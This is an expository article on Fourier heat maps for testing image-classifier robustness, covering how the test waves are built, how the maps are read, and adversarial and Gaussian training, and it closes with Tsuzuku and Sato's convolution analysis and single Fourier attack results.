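# Fourier-basis testing of image classifier robustness

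## Spatial frequency in images, and the classifiers compared

Fourier-basis testing measures which patterns of coarse or fine detail cause errors in an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "frog" or "truck" to a photograph. The tester adds one regular wave of light and dark stripes to every image in a test set, counts how often the classifier gets the label wrong, and repeats the count for stripes of other widths and directions. The error rates form a map called the Fourier heat map. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used such maps in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* to study why training a classifier to withstand random noise often makes it less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. They proposed that the frequency of the disturbance explains much of this trade-off. Most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns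 the networks of those years, chiefly convolutional ones, which slide small filters across the image.

### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale photograph is a grid of numbers from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour photograph is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Plotting the brightness along one row of pixels gives a jagged line, and any such line is exactly equal to a sum of smooth waves with different heights and starting points. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes the Fourier transform as rewriting a signal as a weighted sum of these waves, which it calls shifted sinusoids. For a whole image, each wave is a pattern of parallel stripes, like corrugated iron seen from above.

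The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds the weight of each sheet. For an image x with M rows and N columns, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, give it as

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

Here x(m,n) is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n. The exponential combines a cosine wave and a sine wave, since e^{iθ} = cos θ + i sin θ, where i is the square root of −1. The formula multiplies the image by this wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The total is large if bright pixels tend to fall on the wave's crests and dark ones in its troughs, but the products mostly cancel if the brightness is unrelated to the wave.

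On a square image, the index u is the number of light-dark cycles from top to bottom, and v is the number from left to right. The wave (0, 3) has vertical stripes, with three cycles across the image, and (3, 0) has horizontal stripes. The wave (3, 4) has slanting stripes, with five cycles per image width measured at right angles to the stripes. The ratio of u to v determines the stripes' orientation, and √(u² + v²) is the spatial frequency.

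Each F(u,v) is a complex number whose amplitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. Sliding a picture sideways changes only the phases (Brown University lecture slides, 2017). Phase matters a great deal for recognition. A demonstration at Harvey Mudd College swaps the phases of a cat photograph and a panda photograph, but not the amplitudes, to illustrate that phase carries far more of the visual information.

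At u = v = 0 the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so this zero-frequency term is the sum of all the pixel values, a measure of overall brightness. The highest frequency is limited because a wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough. A row of 32 pixels can therefore hold at most 16 cycles, the Nyquist limit. A wave of 17 cycles, sampled at 32 points, gives the same pixel values as a wave of 15 cycles with a different phase, so indices above 16 in the formula correspond to frequencies below 16 cycles.

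Researchers usually draw the spectrum with the zero-frequency term in the centre, so that distance from the centre gives frequency and direction gives orientation. For a 32×32 image, the finest vertical and horizontal stripes lie at the edges of the spectrum, and the finest pattern, a one-pixel chequerboard, lies in the corner, at a radius of 16√2 (about 22.6). Because pixel values are real numbers, each wave appears as two points of equal amplitude on opposite sides of the centre.

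The transform loses no information, because an inverse formula adds the waves back together and returns the original image. Fleet and Jepson describe the transform, suitably scaled, as an orthonormal change of basis, which expresses the same image in rotated coordinates. Rotation preserves length, so the total energy of an image or a disturbance (the sum of its squared values) is the same whether computed over pixels or over waves. This makes it meaningful to ask how much of the energy lies at each frequency.

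### Low, middle and high frequencies

Low frequencies carry a photograph's global structure and shapes, and high frequencies carry local detail such as edges and borders, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023). But a sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies, and the high ones make it sharp. Middle frequencies carry structure of intermediate size, perhaps the scale of a wheel or a window in a small picture of a car.

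Both the low and high frequencies in an image contain information that a classifier can use. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs after filtering out most of the spectrum. With only low frequencies left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy still exceeded 30% on a task with a thousand possible labels. Accuracy exceeded 50% with only high frequencies left, although people could barely see the remaining detail.

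There is no agreed boundary between low and high frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues draw the largest circle that fits inside the spectrum and divide its radius into three equal parts. For an image N pixels wide, the boundaries fall at radii of N/6 and N/3, or about 5.3 and 10.7 for a 32-by-32 image. A low-frequency wave therefore takes more than six pixels to complete a cycle, a mid-frequency wave between three and six, and a high-frequency wave fewer than three. The corners outside the circle count as high frequency.

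Yin and colleagues instead use squares that vary with the experiment. One of their low-frequency bands is only three cells wide, so it includes only waves of at most one cycle in each direction. The "low" band in the thirds scheme extends five times as far. Their high-frequency filter is a square centred on the chequerboard corner. Taken literally, this excludes exactly vertical stripes, however fine, because they don't vary from top to bottom. Chen and colleagues use a circle and widen it step by step.

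Image size also affects what counts as high frequency. A wave of five cycles has a period of about six pixels in a 32-pixel image and about 45 pixels in a 224-pixel one. The main heat maps that Yin and colleagues drew for 224-pixel photographs show only the central 63 by 63 cells, up to 31 cycles in each direction. At that image size, the thirds scheme would put its first boundary at a radius of 37, so nearly everything on those maps would be low frequency, even towards the edges. A claim that a model is "robust at high frequencies" is therefore hard to interpret without the cut-off.

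Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, near the centre of the spectrum. Amplitude in natural images tends to fall in inverse proportion to frequency, a "1/f" rule that *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* (2018) attributes to several earlier studies of natural scenes. Under this rule, a wave of ten cycles has about a tenth of the amplitude of a wave of one cycle and a hundredth of its energy. The outer rings contain more waves, which partly offsets this fall. By a rough calculation, if a 32-pixel image followed the rule exactly, about two thirds of the energy inside the circle would be in the low band, a fifth in the middle band and an eighth in the high band, excluding the zero-frequency term. Individual scenes can differ widely from the rule. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* (2026)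 reports exponents between −0.20 and −1.74, where 1/f would be −1, for the light that reaches one pigment of the human eye.

Independent random noise at every pixel, by contrast, has equal energy on average at every frequency. Compared with a photograph, it is faint at low frequencies, where the photograph is strong, and conspicuous at high ones. Yin and colleagues therefore call a disturbance "high frequency" relative to natural images, so noise counts as high frequency even though its own spectrum is flat.

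### The test images and the size of a disturbance

This work repeatedly uses two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and the networks here usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built corrupted versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, spanning noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is its small-image counterpart. Both are for testing, and Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions. They stored the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image also has a little JPEG damage.

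Two kinds of robustness are often confused. Average-case robustness is accuracy under disturbances chosen without regard to the classifier or the image. Worst-case, or adversarial, robustness is accuracy under the most damaging small disturbance that a search can find for that classifier. A Fourier heat map is an average-case measure, because the tester picks the wave in advance and adds it to every image alike.

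Researchers use two measures to compare the sizes of disturbances. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If a disturbance raises or lowers four pixels by 0.1 each, its l2 norm is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and its l-infinity norm is 0.1. If it changes only one pixel, by 0.2, both norms are 0.2. A limit on the l-infinity norm therefore allows a small change to every pixel at once, while a limit on the l2 norm restricts the combined size of the changes, which may be spread across many pixels or concentrated in one.

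### Three ways of training

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. A *naturally trained* model learns from ordinary photographs, altered only by random flips and crops. Yin and colleagues also used flips and crops in their other training methods, so those methods differ from natural training only in what they add.

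*Gaussian data augmentation* adds fresh random noise to every pixel of every training image. For each batch, Yin and colleagues drew the noise level at random between zero and a maximum standard deviation, which was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then clipped the noisy pixel values to that scale. The noise is not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

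*Adversarial training* does aim. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this expression θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, 𝔼 for the average over the data, and S for the set of permitted disturbances δ, for instance all those with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. The inner part looks for the disturbance that increases the loss most, and the outer part chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that disturbance.

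Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Work out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by a small fixed step in that direction.
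3. Cut back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, then return to step 2 until the set number of rounds is complete.

For CIFAR-10, the search runs for seven rounds with a step of 2 and an ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The network then trains on the altered image with the correct label, and the search starts over the next time that image comes up.

To check how close PGD gets to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of five images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses for any one image clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence that a search guided by gradients won't find much more damaging disturbances, though they grant that isolated ones could exist. In practice, "worst case" means the worst disturbance such a search found.

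The label "adversarially trained" also covers more than one method. Krishnamachari and colleagues limited the l2 norm of the disturbance instead, to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a subset of ImageNet. The l-infinity limit of 8 allows an l2 norm of up to about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, if every value changes by the full amount. Gaussian noise at the 0.1 maximum has an l2 norm of roughly 5.5 before clipping, more than three times as large. The disturbances in adversarial training are comparatively small, so its distinguishing feature is how it chooses their direction.

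Adversarial training lowers accuracy on undisturbed photographs. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly after natural training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% correctly. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models show the same ordering on clean images: 96.3% for natural training, 93.7% for Gaussian augmentation and about 87% for adversarial training. Their adversarially trained model therefore misclassifies about 13% of images before any Fourier wave is added, compared with less than 4% for the naturally trained one.

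## How a Fourier heat map is made

A Fourier heat map for CIFAR-10 has 1,024 cells, one for each position in the spectrum of a 32-by-32 image. Yin and colleagues briefly define how to fill them, but how to interpret the result depends on the wave's size, its sign and the position of its crests.

### Building a wave

Yin and colleagues start from a matrix U(i,j) with the same shape as one colour channel of the image. The indices i and j count cycles down and across the image, as u and v do in the transform. The matrix must have real entries and an l2 norm of 1, and its Fourier transform must be zero everywhere except at (i,j) and at the mirror position on the opposite side of the centre. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the same wave as a cosine. For a square image N pixels wide, their formula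 becomes

$$U_{m,n}=A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(im+jn)}{N}-\varphi\right)$$

where m and n are the pixel's row and column, φ is the phase, and the amplitude A makes the norm equal to 1. For nearly all waves A is √2/N, or about 0.044 when N is 32.

The wave needs two positions in the spectrum because the transform uses complex exponentials, and a single exponential has complex values, while an image's pixels must be real. A cosine is half the sum of two exponentials, one at (i,j) and the other at (−i,−j), which turn in opposite directions so that their imaginary parts cancel. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), who developed a similar test at about the same time, state the general rule that an image is real-valued exactly when every entry of its transform is the complex conjugate of the entry at the mirror position, meaning that the two entries have the same amplitude and opposite phases.

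MIT Lincoln Laboratory's documentation page *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases* gives an example on a 3-by-3 grid, which is small enough to check by hand. One wave has the values 0.33, 0.12 and −0.46 along every row, and the squares of its nine values add up to 1, allowing for rounding. Its transform has equal amplitudes in two opposite cells and zero in the other seven. The software returns only five waves for the nine cells because four waves fill two cells each and the fifth, a uniform grey, fills the centre.

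On a 32-by-32 grid, four cells pair with themselves: the zero-frequency cell, the finest vertical stripes, the finest horizontal stripes and the one-pixel chequerboard. The other 1,020 cells form 510 pairs, so there are 514 distinct waves. The tester can compute one error rate per pair and copy it into both cells, which is why the map looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees. The map may look different when flipped left to right, because waves such as (3, 4) and (3, −4) slant in opposite directions and a classifier could tolerate one better than the other. Training with random left-right flips makes a large difference unlikely.

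Yin and colleagues' definition leaves the phase open, since sliding the stripes sideways changes neither the norm nor the pair of positions. Soklaski and colleagues set the phase to π/4, an eighth of a cycle, and describe the two definitions and their implementations as exactly equivalent. The formula in Tsuzuku and Sato also gives a phase of π/4, apart from its sign. One benefit of this phase is that no wave disappears, whereas with a phase of π/2 all four self-mirrored waves would be zero at every pixel.

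The phase also affects the largest pixel change at some frequencies. For example, if vertical stripes repeat every four pixels, a phase of zero places the pixels at a crest, a zero, a trough and another zero. A phase of π/4 brightens two neighboring pixels and darkens the next two, all by the same amount. Both versions have the same l2 norm, but the largest pixel change is 1.41 times as big in the first.

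Fixing the phase leaves a gap in the test. Reversing the wave's sign moves the stripes by half a cycle, so the test covers two positions of each wave. It omits the stripes moved by a quarter of a cycle, which are a direction at right angles to the first. A 32-by-32 channel has 1,024 independent directions, and the map samples 514 of them. The gap is probably minor when results are averaged over many images, because objects appear at varying places in photographs.

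### Filling the cells

With the waves in hand, the test runs as follows:

1. Choose a frequency (i,j), build U(i,j) and multiply it by the chosen norm v.
2. For each colour channel of each test image, draw a sign r, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Replace the channel X with X + rvU(i,j).
3. Clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Classify the altered images and write the share of wrong labels into cell (i,j) and its mirror cell.
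5. Repeat for the next frequency.

Because each colour channel gets its own random sign, the stripes are usually coloured. All three signs match a quarter of the time, which gives light and dark stripes. Otherwise, one channel has the opposite sign from the other two, and the stripes alternate between two colours, such as green and magenta. At zero frequency, the wave brightens, darkens or tints the whole picture. Tsuzuku and Sato instead add the wave with the same sign to every channel.

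Soklaski and colleagues describe the clipping step explicitly. Yin and colleagues mention clipping only for their data augmentation experiments, but the usage notes for their released code, *Generate Fourier heat maps of image classification models*, list lower and upper clipping limits as options. Clipping matters most for very bright or very dark pictures. If a pixel has a value of 0.95 and the wave would add 0.18, the pixel stops at 1 and changes by only 0.05. Clipping therefore makes the norm of the disturbance smaller than its nominal value, and flattening the wave's crests adds some other frequencies.

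For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues averaged each error rate over 1,000 images drawn at random from the test set, so a whole map takes 514,000 classifications per model. At a true error rate of 50%, the standard error of a cell is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points; at 10% it is about 0.9 points. Roughly one cell in twenty should differ from its true value by more than two standard errors, so a single odd-looking cell means little. A patch of odd-looking neighbouring cells is better evidence, unless all the cells share the same 1,000 images, which tends to make their errors correlated. Differences between training runs add to this sampling error. Soklaski and colleagues trained four networks for each method, from different random seeds, and reported the average.

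ImageNet maps require far more computation. The central 63-by-63 square has 1,985 distinct waves, and Yin and colleagues tested each one on all 50,000 validation images, for a total of about 99 million classifications per model. The standard error falls to about 0.2 points. The full 224-by-224 spectrum has 25,090 distinct waves and would need about 1.25 billion classifications at the same precision, which may be why the main maps stop at 31 cycles. Testers do not need to write the procedure themselves, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Augmentations* lists a heat-map function among tools derived from the work of Soklaski and colleagues.

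### How large the wave is

Yin and colleagues set the norm v to 4 for CIFAR-10. If that norm applies to each colour channel of 1,024 pixels, the root-mean-square change is 4/32, or 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1. A typical wave peaks at √2 times that, about 0.18, or 45 on the 0 to 255 scale. The wave (0, 3) adds three vertical stripes that are visible to the eye. Its changes in the first five columns are 0.125, 0.173, 0.163, 0.098 and 0, so a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 in the second column becomes 0.673 or 0.327, depending on the wave's sign.

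The norm of 4 probably applies to each channel separately, not to all three together. Yin and colleagues define the wave for a single channel and say they perturb each channel independently, but their usage notes call the setting the l2 norm of the perturbations, which could mean either. Soklaski and colleagues, who consider their implementation equivalent, scale the wave to the chosen norm and then add it to each channel, which supports the per-channel reading. The total norm over three channels is then 4√3, or about 6.9. If 4 were instead the total, every pixel change given above would shrink by a factor of 1.73, and the crest would be about 26 on the 0 to 255 scale.

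For ImageNet the norm is much larger, at 15.7, but it is spread over 50,176 pixels per channel. The root-mean-square change is 15.7/224, or 0.070, and the peak change is about 0.099, so pixels change by a little more than half as much as in the CIFAR-10 test.

Tsuzuku and Sato instead cap the largest pixel change at 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and 20/255 for ImageNet. The table converts these settings to a common scale, assuming a typical wave and a per-channel norm. The last row gives the usual limit in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, for a disturbance that changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

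| Test | l2 norm per channel | Root-mean-square change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 32/255 | 45/255 |
| Soklaski and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 16/255 | 23/255 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 7/255 | 10/255 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | 15.7 | 18/255 | 25/255 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, ImageNet | 12.4 | 14/255 | 20/255 |
| Adversarial training limit, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

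The CIFAR-10 wave in the first row is therefore well outside the range that adversarial training covers. It also differs from the noise in Gaussian data augmentation, despite having a similar norm. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 3.2 per channel, but it is spread over all 1,024 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 along each. The wave has its entire norm of 4 in a single direction, which is forty times the noise's typical size there.

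The choice of norm also determines how much contrast the map has. Soklaski and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 network trained only with flips and crops, whose clean error rate was 5.7%. Averaged over all waves, its error rate was 24% at a norm of 1, 46% at 2, 60% at 3 and 68% at 4. For the most damaging wave, it rose from 83% to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. When many cells are close to the error rate of random guessing, it is hard to see on the map which waves are more damaging. In one set of ImageNet maps that Yin and colleagues drew at a norm of 40, the error rate was at least 95% over a large area around the centre.

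### What a cell measures in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the effect of a wave exactly. Suppose the classifier separates greyscale pictures of frogs from pictures of trucks by a weighted sum of the pixel values, s(X) = w·X + b. The dot means "multiply pixel by pixel and add up", w holds one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. A positive score means "frog". Adding the wave changes the score by

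$$s(X+rvU)-s(X)=r\,v\,(w\cdot U)$$

Since U has length 1, w·U is the component of the weight vector along the wave. The formula doesn't contain the image, so if we ignore clipping, every image's score changes by the same amount, apart from the sign.

If the component is 0.2 and v is 4, the score moves up or down by 0.8. A frog image with a score of 0.6 ends at 1.4 or −0.2, so it is misclassified as a truck half the time. A frog image with a score of 0.9 is classified correctly in both cases. If the component were 0.1, the score would move by only 0.4, and both images would always be classified correctly. A low error rate in a cell can therefore come from a small weight component along that wave or from scores that are far from the boundary.

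The random sign also limits the errors in this example, because half the time the wave moves a picture further onto the correct side. If the classifier got every clean picture right, no wave could raise its expected error rate above 50%. With ten classes and three channels, a wave can cause errors in many more ways.

Deep networks are not linear, so their response to a wave depends on the image. The formula still roughly holds when the wave is small enough that the network is almost linear around each image, but a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 is probably too large for that.

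### Reading the map

Published maps differ in where they put the low frequencies, which matters when comparing them. Yin and colleagues follow the usual layout and put them in the centre. Tsuzuku and Sato leave the transform in its raw order, which puts the highest-frequency pattern, the chequerboard, in the centre and the low frequencies in the four corners. A bright spot in the centre therefore means sensitivity to broad variations in brightness or colour on Yin and colleagues' maps, but sensitivity to fine detail on Tsuzuku and Sato's.

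The two groups also measure different quantities. Yin and colleagues plot the error rate, the share of images the classifier mislabels after the wave is added. Tsuzuku and Sato plot the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. They compute it on one randomly chosen batch for each frequency. Suppose a classifier labels 87 of 100 clean images correctly. After a wave is added, it mislabels 20 of those, correctly labels two of the 13 it had got wrong, and switches three others from one wrong label to another. The error rate is 31% and the fool ratio is 25%.

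A harmless wave gives a fool ratio of zero but leaves the error rate at its clean value. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, that clean error rate is about nine percentage points higher for the adversarially trained model than for the naturally trained one. A slightly higher error rate in the centre of the adversarially trained model's map therefore doesn't prove that low-frequency waves harm it more. The released code returns the clean result along with the map, so the tester can subtract it.

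The area of a coloured region can also mislead, because most of the map's cells are high frequency. Under the thirds scheme of Krishnamachari and colleagues, a 32-by-32 map has 89 cells in the low band, 268 in the middle band and 667 in the high band, so an average over all cells gives the high band nearly two thirds of the weight. Soklaski and colleagues encountered the same imbalance when they drew waves at random for training, and they sampled evenly over frequency instead.

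### Equal norms and unequal disturbances

Every wave in a map has the same norm, so the root-mean-square pixel change is the same in every cell, apart from the effect of clipping. However, high-frequency waves are much stronger than low-frequency ones relative to the photograph's own content at the same frequency, because amplitude in natural images falls roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency.

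In a 32×32 greyscale image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and whose spectrum follows the 1/f rule exactly, the wave of one cycle has a norm of roughly 2 and the wave of ten cycles a norm of roughly 0.2. A test wave with a norm of 4 is therefore twice as strong as the image's own wave at one cycle, but twenty times as strong at ten. If the error rate is higher towards the edge of a map, part of the reason may be that the test wave is much stronger there relative to the image's own content.

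Whether this is a flaw depends on which disturbance the tester cares about. Equal norms suit random pixel noise, since its spectrum is flat. Fog puts most of its energy into low frequencies, and a map drawn at equal norms may be a poor guide to how a model handles that much low-frequency change. A tester could instead make each wave's size proportional to the average amplitude of photographs at its frequency. The map would then measure how much a given percentage change in the image's content at each frequency matters. Comparisons between models are safer than comparisons between frequencies, because in any one cell both models receive a wave of the same size.

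### Maps of hidden layers

An error rate registers a wave only when it changes whether a label is right. Yin and colleagues also drew maps of the change inside the network, where smaller effects are visible. A network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for the next. For layer h, call that list z_h(X). The tester runs the clean image and the disturbed image through the network, measures the l2 distance between the two lists, and averages over n images:

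$$Z_h[i,j]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left\|z_h\big(X^{(\ell)}\big)-z_h\big(\tilde X^{(\ell)}_{i,j}\big)\right\|$$

Here X̃ is the image with wave (i,j) added. The calculation does not require correct labels. Yin and colleagues applied it at five points in their CIFAR-10 network: after the first convolutional layer, after each of three blocks of layers, and at the logits, the final class scores used to pick the label. Comparing the maps shows at what depth a wave's effect grows or fades. The first convolutional layer is a set of linear filters, so its map is close to a plot of how strongly those filters pass each frequency, almost regardless of the photograph.

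The raw distances are hard to compare between layers or models because layers differ in how many numbers they produce and how large those numbers typically are. In many networks, multiplying a layer's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave every prediction unchanged but make the distance at that layer ten times as large. The released code offers a relative scale that sets the largest change in each map to 1, which makes the patterns comparable but discards the overall size of the response. A large change in a hidden layer may also cause no errors if it has no effect on later layers, so these maps help locate a wave's effect inside the network, but robustness is still measured with the error map.

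## Tsuzuku and Sato: why convolutional networks respond to single waves

A heat map shows which waves cause errors, but not why a plain wave disturbs a network so effectively. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, derived an explanation from the mathematics of convolution. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that deep networks are fragile because they behave much like linear classifiers. If so, the directions that disturb a network most should resemble those that most disturb the same network without its nonlinear parts. When that simplified network is a stack of convolutions, a short calculation finds its most disturbing directions.

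### What a convolution does to a wave

A convolutional filter computes the same weighted sum of nearby pixels at every position in the image. Take a row of eight pixels and the filter (−1, 2, −1), which doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. Flat stretches give zero and edges give large values. The first and last pixels each lack a neighbour, so suppose that the row wraps around. The layer is then a matrix whose first row is (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1). This matrix is circulant, which means that each further row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

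Now let the input be a wave with k cycles. The two neighbours of any pixel on the wave add up to 2cos(2πk/8) times the pixel's own value, so the layer multiplies every pixel by the same number, its gain at that frequency:

$$g(k)=2-2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{8}\right)$$

For example, the two-cycle wave 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 becomes 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, and the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1, … becomes four times as large. An asymmetric filter would also shift the wave sideways without changing its frequency. No circulant matrix mixes frequencies, because the Fourier basis diagonalises every such matrix. When the input is written as a sum of waves, the matrix multiplies each wave by its own gain.

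| Cycles across the 8 pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the edge filter (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Gain of the blur filter (1, 2, 1) | 4 | 3.41 | 2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Gain of the edge filter followed by the blur filter | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

No other input of the same l2 norm changes the output more than the wave with the largest gain. Any input is a sum of waves, and the layer multiplies the energy of each wave by its squared gain. The ratio of output energy to input energy is therefore a weighted average of the squared gains, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For the edge filter, the largest squared gain is 16, and only the alternating pattern reaches it. A single bright pixel has equal energy at every frequency, so its norm grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, compared with 4 for the alternating pattern.

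The frequencies to which a trained network is sensitive depend on the filters it has learned, so the calculation does not single out a particular frequency. The blur filter has its largest gain at zero frequency, and the edge filter has its largest gain at the highest frequency. When one follows the other, the combined gain peaks in the middle, at two cycles.

### From one filter to a stack of layers

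The same reasoning works in two dimensions. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, show that for one input and one output channel the gains are the amplitudes of the filter's two-dimensional Fourier transform, once the filter is padded with zeros to the size of the image. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix of gains instead of a single number. The layer is still most sensitive to a wave of one spatial frequency, but the wave's strength and sideways shift can differ between colour channels. Tsuzuku and Sato's test waves are the same in all three channels, so they may miss a coloured wave that would cause more errors.

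In a stack of linear convolutions, the gains at each frequency multiply, so the whole stack is also most sensitive to a single wave. Adding layers widens the gap between how much the stack amplifies waves and how much it amplifies other inputs. For example, three edge filters in a row multiply the alternating pattern by 64 but a single bright pixel by only about 30.

Tsuzuku and Sato extend the proof to several standard parts of a network:

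- A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In the example this raises each gain by 1, to 1, 1.59, 3, 4.41 and 5, and the waves remain separate.
- Batch normalisation, once training is over, multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant. That amounts to a convolution with rescaled filters.
- A layer with stride s computes its output only at every s-th position. With stride 2 on eight pixels, the waves of one and three cycles both turn into one-cycle waves on the four remaining positions. The most sensitive direction can then be a mixture of the two. Average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels by its mean, is a special case.

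For a 32-pixel image and stride 2, a sensitive direction mixes at most four positions in the spectrum, spaced 16 apart, along with their mirror positions. The conference version of Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) gives the spacing as the stride s, which would allow far more waves, but the proof in the preprint supports N/s, where N is the image width.

### Where the argument stops holding

Most practical layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. The matrix is then Toeplitz, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the exact Fourier result no longer applies. This makes little difference in the eight-pixel example. The largest possible gain falls from 4 to 3.88, for an alternating pattern that fades towards both ends, and the plain alternating wave still has a gain of 3.77. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution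 of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) uses the wrap-around matrix as an approximation to the zero-padded one. The approximation is probably worse deep inside a network, where the feature maps may be only a few pixels wide and much of each map is close to an edge.

The nonlinear parts are a bigger problem. Most of these networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each convolution, which replaces negative values with zero. It turns 2, 0, −2, 0 into 2, 0, 0, 0, which is no longer one wave. Repeated across the row, this pattern is the sum of a constant 0.5, a two-cycle wave of height 1 and an alternating pattern of height 0.5. In a real network the wave is added to a photograph, so which values the ReLU sets to zero also depends on the photograph. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, mixes frequencies too.

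The proof also covers only the size of the change in the feature maps, and a large change there does not necessarily change the label. Many networks, including ResNets, end by averaging each feature map over all positions, and the average of a wave over whole cycles is zero. In a purely linear network of this kind, with wrap-around padding and no strides, only the zero-frequency wave could change the class scores. The ReLU example suggests that waves reach the scores in practice through rectification, which turned a pattern with an average of zero into one with an average of 0.5. The effect may therefore require the same nonlinearity that violates the proof's assumptions. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may be poor in deep networks. They treat the argument as a reason to expect large disturbances of the hidden layers and rely on experiments for the rest.

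### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato turn the heat map into an attack by choosing the frequency with the highest fool ratio, the one that changes the most predicted labels, and adding that wave to all images. They call this the single Fourier attack. The attacker needs to see only the predicted labels and find two whole numbers, while an unrestricted search over patterns for a 224 × 224 colour image would involve 150,528 values.

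Tsuzuku and Sato tested four convolutional networks on five sets of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (with a hundred classes). The networks were LeNet, a small early design, and the much deeper WideResNet, VGG and DenseNet. They limited the change to each pixel to 10/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 30/255 for the others. Each cell in the table gives two fool ratios in per cent, first for random noise under the same limit and then for the best wave.

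| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
| SVHN | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

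On CIFAR-10, a single wave changed 51 to 82% of predictions, while random noise changed 5 to 8%. This agrees well with the 83% error rate that Soklaski and colleagues measured for their most damaging wave at a similar norm.

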